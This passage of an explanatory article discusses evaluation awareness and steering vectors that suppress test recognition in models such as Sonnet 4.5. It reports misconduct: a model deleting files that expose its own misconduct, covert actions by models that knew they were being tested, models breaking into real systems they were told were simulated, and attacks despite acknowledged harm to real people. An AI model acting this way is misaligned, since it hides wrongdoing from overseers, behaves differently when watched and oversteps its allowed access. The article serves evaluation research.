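Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors could include something related to ethics as well as test awareness, in which case suppressing them would make the model behave worse for a different reason. The company thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior. Steering could also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would expose its misconduct, but with a vector suppressed, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the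 model may have just taken every action available.

Another possible explanation is that steering makes the model gullible. A model in real use also needs to recognize fake invoices, fraud and implausible stories. If steering suppresses "fake or suspicious content", the model may accept instructions that it would have questioned in deployment, and the measured rate would then be too high.

The measured rate of misbehavior could also be too low. Erasure experiments have shown that a lot of information can survive when a direction is removed, and a model that still recognizes the test by other means may keep behaving well for that reason. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, reports that covert behavior became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they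 inserted such remarks. The effect was only partial, and one suggested reason is that the model may remain aware of the test after the visible remarks are removed.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predict behavior without steering. Using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, it compared misaligned and acceptable responses that didn't mention a test. The features distinguished them only slightly better than chance. The features probably play some part in ordinary behavior, but most of the variation has other causes.

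Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which identified scenarios as alignment tests in its reasoning and still took covert actions. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they broke into real systems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. Suppressing the idea of a simulation might make such a model behave better,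 so a developer can't assume that the rate of bad behavior measured under suppression is the worst case.

Developers could test the method by rerunning logged requests from ordinary use, where they already know how the model replied, with the same vectors suppressed. If the vectors represent only the suspicion of a test, and the model had no such suspicion, its behavior should hardly change. If it also becomes more willing to help real users with harmful requests, suppressing the vectors has some other effect, and the rate measured with steering in the honeypots is a poor guide to deployment.
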